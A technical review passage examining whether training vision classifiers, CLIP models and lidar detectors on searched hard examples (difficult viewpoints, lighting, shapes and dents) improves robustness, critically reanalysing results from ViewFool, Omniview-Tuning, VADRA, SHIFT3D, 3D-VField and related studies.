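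### Searching throughout training

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* applies the min–max schedule to camera positions. For each object i, the search learns a distribution pᵢ of difficult viewpoints v, and the network learns from images drawn from it:

min over w of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[ L(F_w(R(v)), yᵢ) ] + λ · H(pᵢ) }.

The part in braces has the same form as ViewFool's objective, an average loss and a reward for variety, with λ = 0.01. Each viewpoint has six parameters, three for rotation and three for position. The search method is GMVFool, which represents pᵢ as a mixture of 15 normal distributions.

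The training data came from IM3D, a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers fitted a fast version of NeRF to each object and used nine objects per class for training and one for testing. They fine-tuned two classifiers for 60 epochs, with one difficult render for every 32 ImageNet photographs.

Searching from scratch for every object in every epoch would have been too slow, so the program optimised all 900 training objects in the first epoch, then updated only one object per class in each later epoch. It made 50 updates per object in the first epoch and 10 in later ones, each using 100 sampled viewpoints. If each sample needed one render, this took 4.5 million renders in the first epoch and 100,000 in each later one. Updating every object would have taken 900,000 renders per later epoch. Ruan and colleagues report in *Omniview-Tuning* that training a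 ResNet-50 this way still takes about 400 GPU hours.

The table compares classifiers trained only on photographs with the same classifiers after viewpoint training. ViewFool uses a single normal distribution for each object.

| Network | Training | ImageNet photographs | ViewFool viewpoints | GMVFool viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs only | 85.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With difficult viewpoints | 85.7% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
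| ViT-B/16 | Photographs only | 92.9% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | With difficult viewpoints | 92.6% | 82.8% | 83.1% |

Both networks improved by more than 50 points on difficult viewpoints, while their accuracy on photographs almost stayed the same. The high proportion of photographs in the training data probably helped preserve that accuracy. The test objects were new to the networks, so this result is stronger than the one Alcorn and colleagues reported for AlexNet in 2019, when training on odd poses mostly helped with the training objects. Using nine objects per class may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different networks and searches.

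Other evidence suggests the repair is less complete. On ImageNet-V, a fixed set of difficult views made from different objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 28.2% to 39.0%. The paper also reports 75.5% accuracy for its retrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-V+, where the best of 40 standard networks scored 29.4%. However, ImageNet-V+ also shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 classes, and these appear to be the IM3D collection itself. If so, the retrained network had already seen most of them.

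### Keeping the viewpoints varied

If the search keeps returning the same few viewpoints, the network can learn those and remain weak elsewhere. GMVFool is designed to prevent this by using a mixture of normal distributions. With five in the mixture, it fooled ResNet-50 on 91.56% of images, almost the same as ViewFool's 91.50%, but the entropy of its viewpoint distribution was −0.69 instead of −10.14. That is equivalent to making the range of viewpoints about five times as wide in each of the six parameters.

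The extra variety in GMVFool's viewpoints modestly improved training. ResNet-50 scored 59.8% against ViewFool's viewpoints after training with GMVFool, and 55.1% after training with ViewFool. The difference was less than one point against GMVFool's viewpoints. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on difficult viewpoints, regardless of which search found them.

The mixture still became less diverse as training continued. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan and colleagues report that the network can then overfit catastrophically to a limited range of viewpoints. Objects of the same class, such as sofas, tend to be hard to recognise from similar directions, so half of the time their program draws an object's viewpoints from the distribution it learned for another object in the class. This adds variety without another search. Sharing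 distributions too often made the results worse, as did using too many normal distributions in the mixture.

### Omniview-Tuning

Ruan and colleagues designed Omniview-Tuning for CLIP-type models. It avoids new renders during training by choosing difficult views from a collection of existing images.

One training dataset has 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects. It combines frames from videos of real objects with 100 renders of each of 24,495 synthetic objects, all from viewpoints in the upper hemisphere. Another model wrote a caption for each image. Its instructions included the correct category because, without it, the model sometimes named the wrong object in an unusual view.

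Leaving out a small margin term, the training objective is

min over w of { L_caption + λ · Σᵢ max over Oᵢ of Σ d(zᵢⱼ, cᵢ), for j in Oᵢ }.

L_caption rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption. The list zᵢⱼ contains the model's features for view j of object i, cᵢ is a weighted average of the features from all of that object's views, d measures the distance between zᵢⱼ and cᵢ, and Oᵢ is a set of five views. The maximum is therefore easy to find. Before each epoch, the program picks the five views whose features are furthest from the average, and training then moves those features closer to that average.

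This takes much less computation than searching with a renderer, but it can miss failures between the stored images. If 100 views are spread at random over a hemisphere, a typical view is about 7 degrees from its nearest neighbour. The camera failures that Madan and colleagues found were often much closer than that to a correctly classified view. The five outliers also may not be failures, because a view can have unusual features and still receive the right label.

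Ruan and colleagues reduced the risk of damaging the models' other abilities by training only a small set of added weights, 6.6 million out of 151 million in the smallest OpenCLIP model. They also included ImageNet photographs in the training data. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning.

| Test | OpenCLIP, small | OpenCLIP, large | MetaCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% → 61.9% | 65.7% → 72.2% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
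| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

All three models improved on both viewpoint tests, but by much more on ImageNet-V+. Their training data included IM3D, so it probably contained many of the ImageNet-V+ objects. The gains of 2 to 7.5 points on ImageNet-V are probably a better guide to how the models would perform on new objects.

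The paper describes the loss of accuracy on other tests as minimal, but that judgment rests on averages. The small OpenCLIP model lost more than ten points on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other unusual depictions of objects. Its average fell by less partly because it gained eight points on another test. ImageNet accuracy held up, but the tuning data included ImageNet's training photographs, so this result is weak evidence that the models kept abilities outside the tuning data. The large models generally lost less.

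### Effects on models that answer in words

Repairing an image encoder can also improve a larger system that uses it. Ruan and colleagues tuned OpenAI's large CLIP model and used it to replace the original image encoder in LLaVA. The share of ImageNet-V+ objects that LLaVA named exactly rose from 20.4% to 26.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 21.2% to 26.4% in the 13-billion-parameter version. Performance on ordinary photographs changed by less than one point. But both versions still failed to exactly name nearly three quarters of the objects in difficult views.

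More recent work has trained vision-language models on extra views without selecting the hard ones. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen models on rendered scenes, with tasks such as counting objects and giving their positions. The answers don't depend on the camera, so the researchers copied each one to the scene's three other views, which made the dataset about 3.5 times as large.

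The extra views helped Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average F1 score (combining precision and recall) rose by 0.20 over the baseline to 0.924. The same data made training unstable for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its F1 score for structured scene descriptions fell from 0.88 to 0.37, and only 39 of 100 outputs contained any object that a program could read. The researchers therefore recommend single-view training as safer for the weaker model. Adding only a model's hardest views could carry a similar risk, since even correctly labelled ordinary views can destabilise a model.

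## Does searching for hard examples beat random variation?

Most retraining experiments compare the repaired network with one that received no new images, so the improvement might come from the search or from having extra renders of any kind. Domain randomisation produces extra renders with less computation because it needs no search.

A fair test gives search and random sampling the same allowed set and the same number of training images, and counts every render, including those the search discards. If a search renders 30 images for each one it keeps, a random sampler with the same number of renders could supply 30 times as many training images, or keep only the hardest of every 30.

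### When failures are rare

Suppose failures fill 0.1% of the allowed set. The probability that n random renders all miss them is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 renders. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the sampler needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

One failure is little to train on, and if one scene in 1,000 fails, collecting 100 failures takes about 100,000 random renders. Nearly all of those renders show scenes the network already handles. A search saves renders if it needs fewer than 1,000 per failure. More generally, if a share p of the allowed set fails, a search must need fewer than 1/p renders per failure to beat random sampling.

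Failure rates on random samples vary widely between experiments. One of the face recognition networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested failed on one in 1,000 random synthetic faces, while the ResNet-18 that Madan and colleagues trained misclassified about one in four random renders. CMA-Search could use about 150 renders per attempt and succeeded 71% of the time, or as many as 210 renders per failure. This made it a slower way to collect hard examples than random sampling, although its failures may be more informative because they lay very close to correctly classified scenes.

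The failure rate also falls as a network improves, so random sampling may work better early in training and search may work better later.

### Oranges under a projector

Liu and colleagues compared random lighting with searched lighting by training three versions of a 16-layer WideResNet classifier on CIFAR-100. The first received no extra images, the second received 100 renders of oranges under random lighting, and the third received 100 renders under lighting chosen to fool the network. In each of the 150 epochs (passes through the data), they drew new random lighting and updated the searched lighting.

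The renders showed digital oranges from ten directions against plain backgrounds ranging from black to white. Each search stopped when the network made a mistake or after 30 steps, a limit meant to avoid extremes such as turning the lights off. Early in training, small changes in the light fooled the network. Later, the search needed large changes and sometimes failed to fool it within 30 steps.

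For the test, Liu and colleagues took 500 photographs of real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks for each kind of training.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and randomly lit oranges | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and oranges under searched lighting | 65.8% |

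Random lighting produced more than half of the total improvement. Searched lighting added another 25.4 points with the same number of training images.

However, the search could use up to 30 times as many renders as random lighting, which used 15,000 over the whole of training. With that many renders, a random sampler could have produced 3,000 images of oranges per epoch and kept the hardest 100. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of following gradients from the benefit of choosing hard images by any method.

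The lighting ranges differed too. Random lighting changed each of the 147 lighting coefficients by up to 0.5. If those changes were uniform, their typical combined length was √(147/12), or 3.5. The search used a step size of 0.05. If that was the length of each step and every search restarted from the original lighting, the search could move at most 1.5 in total. Random lighting would then usually have been further from the original than the lighting the search found, so the search's advantage would have come from the direction of its changes.

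A more serious limitation is that the test contained only oranges, so a network that answered "orange" to everything would score 100%. These networks did not do that, since they still classified about 77% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, but they may have started to mislabel other round objects in strange light as oranges. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the renders enlarged the orange class by a fifth. Both kinds of lighting added the same number of oranges, but training on a misclassified orange shifts the weights further towards the answer "orange" than training on one the network already recognises. Testing the networks on photographs of lemons and tennis balls under the same projector would show whether this happened. Liu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

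### Random changes under equal bounds

In a separate test of 10,000 lights and 10,000 shapes, Liu and colleagues held random and searched changes to the same bounds on lighting coefficients and surface points. The searched changes fooled the classifier more often for both lighting and shape. The shared bounds make this comparison fairer, although a search still uses several renders where a random change uses one. The test measured only how often the changes caused errors and involved no retraining.

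A simple calculation explains why random changes do badly here. Suppose a scene has n parameters that affect the loss equally strongly, and each can change by up to ε. For small changes, the best choice moves every parameter by the full ε in its harmful direction. In a random choice, the harmful and helpful changes mostly cancel, so its typical effect on the loss is only

1/√(3n)

of the maximum, and half the time it lowers the loss. With three rotation angles, the fraction is 33%. It falls to 6% for the 93 lighting coefficients that affect a matte surface and to 0.3% for 30,000 mesh coordinates. A few random guesses can therefore compete with a search over three parameters, as they did in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on flat images, but not with a search over the corner points of a mesh.

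### Halton sampling

Jain and colleagues tested sampling over rotation, which has few parameters. They took the worst of five rotations, chosen either at random or by Halton sampling, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. If several of the five fooled the network, they kept the one that produced the most confident wrong answer.

A Halton sequence is made by writing the counting numbers in some base, reversing their digits and putting them after "0." to make fractions. In base 2, the numbers 1 to 5 are 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11, 0.001 and 0.101, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. Each new value lands in a gap between earlier ones. A second parameter uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9, and a third uses base 5. The base 2 values, scaled to a range of −43 to 43 degrees, give rotations of about 0, −21, 21, −32 and 11 degrees. Five random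 rotations have a one in 16 chance of all turning the object the same way, which would leave half the range untested.

The table shows accuracy on the images each method selected, so a lower figure means a more effective search. The ranges are in radians.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Halton, −0.75 to 0.75 | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Random, −0.75 to 0.75 | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, −0.3 to 0.3 | 75.7% | 79.3% |
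| Random, −0.3 to 0.3 | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Best gradient search | 48.5% | 46.8% |

Halton sampling beat the best gradient search on both networks over the wide range, and it used about the same number of renders. Jain and colleagues call it inefficient because each sample has a low chance of causing an error and finding an effective example takes five times as many trials, but they count an entire gradient search as one trial. Each of their gradient searches took five steps, and each step needs a render. Each step also needs a backward pass through the renderer, which Halton sampling avoids.

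The ranges mostly favoured the gradient searches. Sampling changed only the pose, while the gradient searches also moved the corner points of the mesh. On VGG-16, the iterative fast gradient sign method had the same pose limit as the wide sampling range. When that attack changed only the pose, it reduced accuracy to 61.5%, and even five random rotations reduced it slightly more. On ResNet-50, the attack's steps were three times as large, which let it go well beyond the sampling range, but it still reduced accuracy less than Halton sampling did.

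The table may overstate Halton sampling's advantage over random sampling. Cars made up 42% of the test images. VGG-16 recognised 43.6% of them after random sampling but only 1.7% after Halton sampling, and this gap accounts for more than half of the difference in its overall accuracy. On ResNet-50, cars account for nearly all of the difference. A Halton sequence is fixed, so if the program restarted it for each object, every car received the same five rotations, and one of them may have been difficult for almost any car. A different set of five could give a different result. Over the narrow range, Halton sampling did worse than random sampling on ResNet-50.

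Results were similar on Jain and colleagues' measure of information worth. For VGG-16, wide Halton samples scored 1.11 and the best gradient examples 0.96. For ResNet-50, the scores were nearly identical (0.979 and 0.978), although they conclude that gradient search produced more informative images. They didn't retrain either network on the sampled images, so their experiment shows which method finds errors but not which provides better training data.

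### Adversarial domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws scenes from a fixed distribution. In *VADRA*, Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018) instead adapt the distribution to favour scenes the current network handles poorly. They argue that uniform sampling wastes renders on easy scenes. It can also produce many nearly identical images, such as the same car under slightly different light, because equal steps in the scene parameters don't make equal changes to the image.

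In the notation used earlier, their objective is

min over w of max over p of E[ L(F_w(R(θ)), y) ], with θ drawn from p.

The program alternates between the two halves of this objective. It renders one batch of scenes from p and trains the network on them. It then renders a second batch, measures the network's error, and uses REINFORCE to make hard scenes more likely. The paper's general formula for the reward has a minus sign in front of the error, which would reward easy scenes, contrary to the objective. The reward for object detection does favour hard scenes, because it is the negative of the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes.

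The theory in the paper mainly concerns ordinary domain randomisation. It treats each rendered image as a separate source of data and adapts an existing theorem about learning from many sources. If the network learns equally from m images, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ best possible error + s̄ + 2√((D log 2m − log δ) / 2m).

Here s̄ is the average distance between the sources and the target data, and D measures how many different functions the network can represent. The distance is small if one network could do well on both the source and the target, and if their images are hard to tell apart. Suppose three sources have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Picking one at random risks a distance of 0.6, while using all three gives an average of 0.3, so variety protects against an unlucky choice.

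However, the bound does not show that hard scenes are better. Increasing m makes the last term smaller whichever scenes the program adds, but a search that favours scenes unlike the target data increases s̄. Khirodkar and colleagues use the theory to argue that uniform sampling needs many images, and experiments to show that their sampler needs fewer.

Their first experiment was an artificial task in which a network had to name the colour of CLEVR objects. The sampler controlled the probabilities of 252 combinations of shape, material, colour and size. Random sampling and the adversarial method had the same number of renders per round, but the adversarial method used some of them to update its sampler instead of training the network. It still did better on average over ten runs, because its sampler soon concentrated on small objects. This task suits a search unusually well, because training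 only on small objects was enough for perfect accuracy on the test images, while training only on large ones was not. The network therefore lost little by seeing fewer easy scenes.

The second experiment used Syn2Real, which pairs renders of twelve object classes with photographs. The adversarial sampler chose only which class to render, while pose, camera elevation and lighting varied at random. Average accuracy on the photographs rose from 25.5% with random sampling to 27.1% with the adversarial sampler. Accuracy rose for seven classes, including trucks (3% to 10%) and bicycles (3% to 12%), and fell for five, including trains (55% to 48%) and aeroplanes (48% to 40%). The sampler had rendered more of the classes that the network confused with each other, such as cars and buses, and fewer trains and plants.

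Unlabelled photographs helped far more. Khirodkar and colleagues used them for domain adaptation, which trains the network to extract similar features from renders and photographs. This raised accuracy to 47.6% with random sampling and to 50.5% with a version of the sampler that also favoured renders resembling the photographs.

The third experiment varied the amount of training data. Khirodkar and colleagues trained car detectors on renders of two scenes from VIRAT, a collection of surveillance videos. The sampler set the ground positions of cars, people and distracting shapes, and everything else varied at random. The table gives average precision on the real footage, out of 100.

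| Training images per scene | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random | 96.5 | 88.1 |
| 5,000 adversarial | 97.6 | 94.7 |
| 10,000 random | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| 10,000 adversarial | 98.2 | 96.4 |

The adversarial sampler beat random sampling with 5,000 images, especially in the second scene, where the edge of the frame cut off many cars. With 10,000 images, it did slightly worse than random sampling in both scenes. Khirodkar and colleagues explain that each image contained about ten objects, so 10,000 random images already covered the difficult positions well enough.

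The table counts only training images, not the renders used to measure difficulty. If the sampler used as many renders to measure difficulty as the detector used for training, adversarial sampling with 5,000 training images needed about as many renders as random sampling with 10,000. Random sampling would then have been better in both scenes for the same number of renders. Adversarial sampling is more attractive when training on each image takes much more compute than rendering it.

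### Concentrating on rare scenes

A sampler that selects only for difficulty may underrepresent the scenes the network will usually process. Suppose retraining raises accuracy by 50 points on scenes that make up 0.1% of use but lowers it by one point on all the others. Average accuracy then falls by about 0.95 points. This could still be worthwhile if the rare scenes show a pedestrian behind a parked car, but probably not if the network sorts holiday photographs.

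Khirodkar and colleagues' objective lacks ViewFool's reward for variety. Training partly prevents the sampler from settling on a few hard scenes, because those scenes become easier once the network has learned them. The sampler still became strongly biased toward certain scenes. In depth estimation, it placed people and cars far from the camera, where they covered few pixels. The resulting network became good at judging the depth of small objects, but the paper gives only example pictures for this task, which don't show whether the network became worse at judging large, nearby ones.

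Searching can also concentrate wrong labels in the training data. Suppose 0.1% of the allowed scenes are real failures and another 0.1% have wrong labels, such as "bus" for an object that nobody could recognise as one. A batch of 1,000 random images would contain about one wrong label. A search selects images where the network's prediction differs from the label, so as many as half of the images it finds could have wrong labels.

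The program can limit both problems by sampling hard scenes more often without excluding easy ones, as Lou and colleagues did for their camouflage paint. Lowering their parameter τ shifts the sampling from almost uniform to concentrated on the worst conditions.

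## Do the gains carry over to real images, vehicles and robots?

Researchers who repair a network with rendered images usually test it on images from the same renderer. The network can pass this test by learning how that renderer draws objects such as buses. For the repair to be useful outside the simulator, two separate claims must hold. The failures found in simulation must also occur in reality, and training on them must improve results on real data.

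Rendered examples can reveal a failure that also occurs in real images without helping to fix it, and they can improve a model even if the failures they reveal never occur in reality. A classifier might fail on real overturned buses, but training on rendered ones might only teach it to recognise how the renderer draws paint. Training on dented cars that will never exist might still make a detector rely less on exact shape, which would help it with real cars.

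### The gap between rendered and real images

Rendered and real images differ in the appearance of objects, the surrounding conditions, the sensor, background complexity and scene composition, according to a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*.

Some of these differences are hard to see. Synthetic images tend to vary less than photographs in their finest detail, probably because their textures are simpler. The review describes a remedy called PASTA, which splits each training image into waves of different frequencies and randomly changes the strength of each wave without moving the waves, so the objects keep their shapes. Detectors trained this way do significantly better on real images.

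In their review, Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation to synthetic images helped close the gap with real ones more than adding realism did. They also report that even a few real images in a synthetic training set can improve a detector substantially, though the reason is still unknown. The detector may be learning shortcuts from the synthetic images. If every rendered car has an unnaturally sharp outline, for example, a detector can learn to look for sharp outlines, and a few photographs may be enough to correct this. One study in the review found that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. Adjusting those layers may take much less data than relearning the simple features.

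Researchers can also narrow the gap by changing only one object in a real recording, so the road, the other cars and the sensor noise stay real.

### Staging simulated failures in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether failures found with 3DB also happen in reality. They used a studio room for which they had a fairly accurate 3D model, and real objects with matching meshes. Some objects came from YCB, a standard collection for robotics research, and the team bought and scanned others. Because scans tend to record reflections as part of an object's colour, the team adjusted the textures by hand.

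They rendered the objects in realistic poses around the digital room and ran a ResNet-18 classifier on the images. For each object, they chose five renders the network classified correctly and five it misclassified. They then placed the real object in roughly the same position as in each render, refined the match with a phone app they had built, and photographed it.

In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Because the renders were split evenly between successes and failures, the expected agreement would be 50% if results on renders and photographs were unrelated, however accurate the network was on photographs. The rates at which successes and failures carried over average 85%, so at least 70% of the failures must have carried over, even if every success did.

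The model's results on renders matched its results on the photographs more closely for simple, non-metallic objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise textures might improve the match.

The test covered one older network and one room, which the team had copied digitally. Ruan and colleagues got a less favourable result with AdvDreamer, whose failures recurred in only about half the frames they filmed of real objects. One possible reason is that a stronger search selects more images that are themselves faulty.

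Such checks remain uncommon. Hofmeijer and colleagues write that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for testing detectors than for training them. They cite one study in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests, but warn that the conclusions depend on how well the simulation represents reality.

### Altered objects in real photographs

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020), in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, searched for failures by changing how objects look in photographs. They had no meshes, so they used a learned synthesiser instead of a renderer. One part of it divides an object into regions, which record its pose. Another computes an appearance code for each region, and a decoder turns the regions and codes back into a picture. For example, replacing one bird's codes with another's changes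 the colours and markings but keeps the pose.

To keep the label correct, the search can only mix the codes of real objects from the same class. For region k, the new code is

Vₖ = Σⱼ αₖⱼ · Vₖⱼ,

where Vₖⱼ is the code for that region in real object j. The weights αₖⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so the result always lies between real examples. The program removes the original object from the photograph, fills the hole, pastes in the new version and takes ten gradient steps to increase the detector's loss. In one example, the detector ended up seeing a bird as a dog, and a yellow circle on its body as a frisbee.

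Three people judged each of 250 altered objects, and the majority accepted the original label for 93% of them, compared with 99% for unaltered objects. Wrong labels therefore explain only a small part of the errors.

The target was the detector YOLOv3, which had a mean average precision of 81.2 on 37,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Changing the appearance of one object per photograph lowered this to 62.4, and letting the search also move and resize that object lowered it to 59.5. The drop from appearance alone was therefore 18.8 points, not the more than 20 stated in the abstract. With two altered objects, the score fell to 46.5. YOLOv3 had been trained on these photographs, so it may have lost some accuracy simply because an unfamiliar object had replaced a familiar one.

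Shetty and colleagues then retrained the last two or three layers of the detector on a mixture of original and altered photographs. For comparison, they retrained another copy the same way on original photographs only. The table shows mean average precision on real images, using the best version of the method for each training set. Pascal also contains everyday scenes, UnRel shows objects in unusual relationships, BDD100K contains street scenes from the United States, and D2-City contains street scenes from China.

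| Training set | Test set | Original photographs only | With hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| COCO | Pascal | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| COCO | UnRel | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Pascal | Pascal | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Pascal | UnRel | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| BDD100K | D2-City | 34.7 | 35.1 |

Every score rose, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, with the largest gains on the unusual scenes. Choosing the best version for each training set probably exaggerates the gains slightly.

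Methods that don't search for failures did almost as well. AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of standard changes to whole images, raised the three COCO-trained scores to 47.0, 67.6 and 40.4. Adding one round of hard examples gave 47.8, 68.1 and 41.5, so the gains from the two methods partly added up. Another method, PSIS, swaps objects for others of similar shape, whether or not the result is hard to detect. Its scores of 46.7, 67.5 and 39.8 matched or slightly beat one round of search with one altered object. The search did clearly better on UnRel only after repeated rounds with two altered objects. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more varied objects.

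Without a limit on appearance, the search could change the codes freely and often produced unrealistic objects. Retraining on them made the detector worse, with scores of only 45.8, 65.3 and 37.9.

### Inserting hard vehicles into lidar scans

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures the distance to whatever each beam hits. This produces a cloud of points, and a detector has to draw a box around the points that belong to each vehicle. In *SHIFT3D*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched for vehicles that such a detector would miss. They worked at Cruise, a self-driving car company, so these are the developer's own results.

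A DeepSDF network, g(z, x), represented each vehicle's shape. The shape code z contains 256 numbers. The value of g is negative at points x inside the vehicle, zero on its surface and positive outside. Six more numbers set the vehicle's position and orientation.

To insert a vehicle into a real scan, the program draws a line from the sensor to every recorded point nearby. If the line enters the vehicle, the beam would have hit the vehicle first, so the program moves the point to the vehicle's surface. This gives the vehicle its own points and hides whatever is behind it. The program rejects vehicles that overlap other objects or float above the ground. It models every beam as returning, although dark or shiny surfaces can make real lidar lose points.

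The search needs to know how a change in the shape code moves each point. A point must stay on its beam and on the surface. If e is the direction of the beam and k the distance to the surface, then

dk/dz = −(∂g/∂z) / (e · ∂g/∂x).

Suppose a beam hits the side of a van head-on, so that g falls by 1 for every metre travelled inwards. If raising one number in z by 1 makes the side bulge and lowers g there by 0.1, the formula gives −0.1, so the point moves 10 cm closer to the sensor.

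Chen and colleagues used this to lower the detector's confidence, with a penalty for moving z far from its starting value. A separate search over pose could shift the vehicle by up to 4 metres, tilt it by about 6 degrees and turn it to face any direction. They inserted five kinds of car into 500 scans from Waymo's public dataset and tested the PointPillars detector. The table averages their scores over the five cars. The score equals the detector's average confidence in the inserted vehicle, counting a missed vehicle as zero.

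| Inserted vehicle | Shape changed | Pose changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random change within the same limits | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Searched change | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Low-slung vehicles often fooled the detector, as did vehicles close to trees, fences or other cars.

Chen and colleagues tested whether real vehicles had the same weakness by reconstructing the shapes of 8,000 vehicles from Waymo scans. They found the closest match to each searched shape and inserted it in the same pose. They report that the matches always received lower confidence than the original cars. In the five examples they show, confidence averaged 0.61 for the original cars, 0.37 for the real matches and 0.08 for the searched shapes.

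These results suggest that real vehicles share part of the weakness, but some of the matches looked quite different from the searched shapes. A shape reconstructed from a partial scan might also receive lower confidence than a clean digital model, whatever it resembles. Inserting randomly chosen real vehicles for comparison would help show whether the resemblance matters.

In a pilot study by Chen and colleagues, retraining a detector on hard vehicles appeared to bring little benefit on real data. PointPillars made one pass through 2,000 scans containing hard vehicles, and its average precision for 3D boxes on real Waymo vehicles rose from 61.0 to 61.2. Its average confidence in new hard examples rose from 0.482 to 0.514, but its confidence in the original cars also rose, from 0.751 to 0.774, so most of the improvement may reflect greater confidence in inserted cars of any kind. The learning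 rate was very low, so the study doesn't show what longer or stronger training would do.

### Learned dents and damaged cars

*3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021), from the Technical University of Munich, BMW and other institutions, reports larger gains on real scans. The team learned ways to dent the cars already in the scans, rather than using digital car models.

Each deformation is a grid of 1,656 arrows, spaced 20 cm apart in a car-sized box. To deform a car, the program stretches the grid to fit it and moves each lidar point according to the nearest two arrows. A point can move up to 30 cm, but only along its own beam, because a dent changes how far the beam travels, not its direction. The search adjusts the arrows until PointPillars detects the cars with low confidence.

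These grids can be reused across objects, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new change for each one. The team learned six grids for each of 12 ranges of orientation. During training, the program picks one car in each scan and deforms it with a random grid from the range that matches its orientation.

Lehner and colleagues trained the detectors on KITTI, a set of scans from Germany. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on Waymo's scans from the United States, where cars have different shapes and sizes, and on CrashD, a test set they had made.

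CrashD comes from BeamNG, a driving simulator that models how cars crumple. It has 15,340 scenes with 46,936 cars, some ordinary and some rare (old or sports cars). The team crashed cars into one another at random angles and speeds, then scanned them with a simulated lidar resembling KITTI's. They also scanned a repaired copy of each car in the same place, so any difference in score between the two comes from the damage. But the scenes contain only cars and the ground, so they are much simpler than a street.

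The table shows average precision for three detectors.

| Detector and training | KITTI | Waymo | CrashD: ordinary, damaged | CrashD: rare, undamaged | CrashD: rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.1 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| PointPillars with learned dents | 77.1 | 44.6 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| Second | 78.7 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 32.8 |
| Second with learned dents | 78.6 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 47.5 | 36.1 |
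| Part-A² | 79.2 | 49.8 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 52.3 |
| Part-A² with learned dents | 79.3 | 56.1 | 73.8 | 81.1 | 61.3 |

The evidence about real vehicles comes from the Waymo column, where scores rose by 1 to 6 points. Scores on KITTI hardly changed. The search attacked only PointPillars, but the dents it found were also useful for other detectors.

The gains on CrashD are mostly larger, but a detector that does better on simulated crashes may not do equally well on real ones. A low CrashD score also doesn't necessarily mean the detector missed the car, because a predicted box must overlap the correct one by at least 70% to count. PointPillars scored only 65.2 on undamaged ordinary cars under this rule, but 98.9 when the required overlap was 50%, so most of the lost score came from poorly fitting boxes.

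Lehner and colleagues also tested deformations that obeyed the same limits but had not been adjusted by the search. These raised PointPillars' score on Waymo from 40.9 to 41.6, while the learned deformations raised it to 44.6. The search therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

Stronger attacks made worse training data, so a high attack rate is a poor guide to how useful the examples will be in training. Two methods that computed a separate change for each car hid 96% and nearly 100% of the cars from PointPillars, while the learned dents hid 63%. Training on the stronger attacks lowered the Waymo score slightly, to 39.9 and 40.5. Lehner and colleagues explain that such attacks make cars unrecognisable.

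The gain also depends heavily on the number of orientation ranges used in training. With one range instead of 12, the Waymo score was 40.4, and with 360 it was 40.3, both slightly below the score from ordinary training. If the team chose 12 after seeing the Waymo results, the reported gain is probably too high.

Resizing the KITTI cars to match the average car size in the target dataset, Waymo, raised PointPillars' score to 49.3, a gain more than twice as large as that from the learned dents. Using both raised the score to 51.3. A developer who knows where a system will operate might therefore begin by resizing the training cars to match local ones.

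### Robots that handle unfamiliar objects

For a robot, the correct answer is a sequence of movements, so a hard training example needs both a picture and movements that work. In *Pose6DAug*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) create such examples by putting the hard object into a recording of a successful attempt with a similar object.

They used GR00T-1.5, a vision-language-action model, in the RoboCasa365 simulator, where the model had to pick up an object from a kitchen counter and put it in a cabinet. They ran 200 trials on each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and listed the objects it failed on most often, along with objects absent from its training data. After further trials in different kitchens, they kept eight meshes on which the model succeeded at most 30% of the time, including a doughnut, a measuring cup and two teapots.

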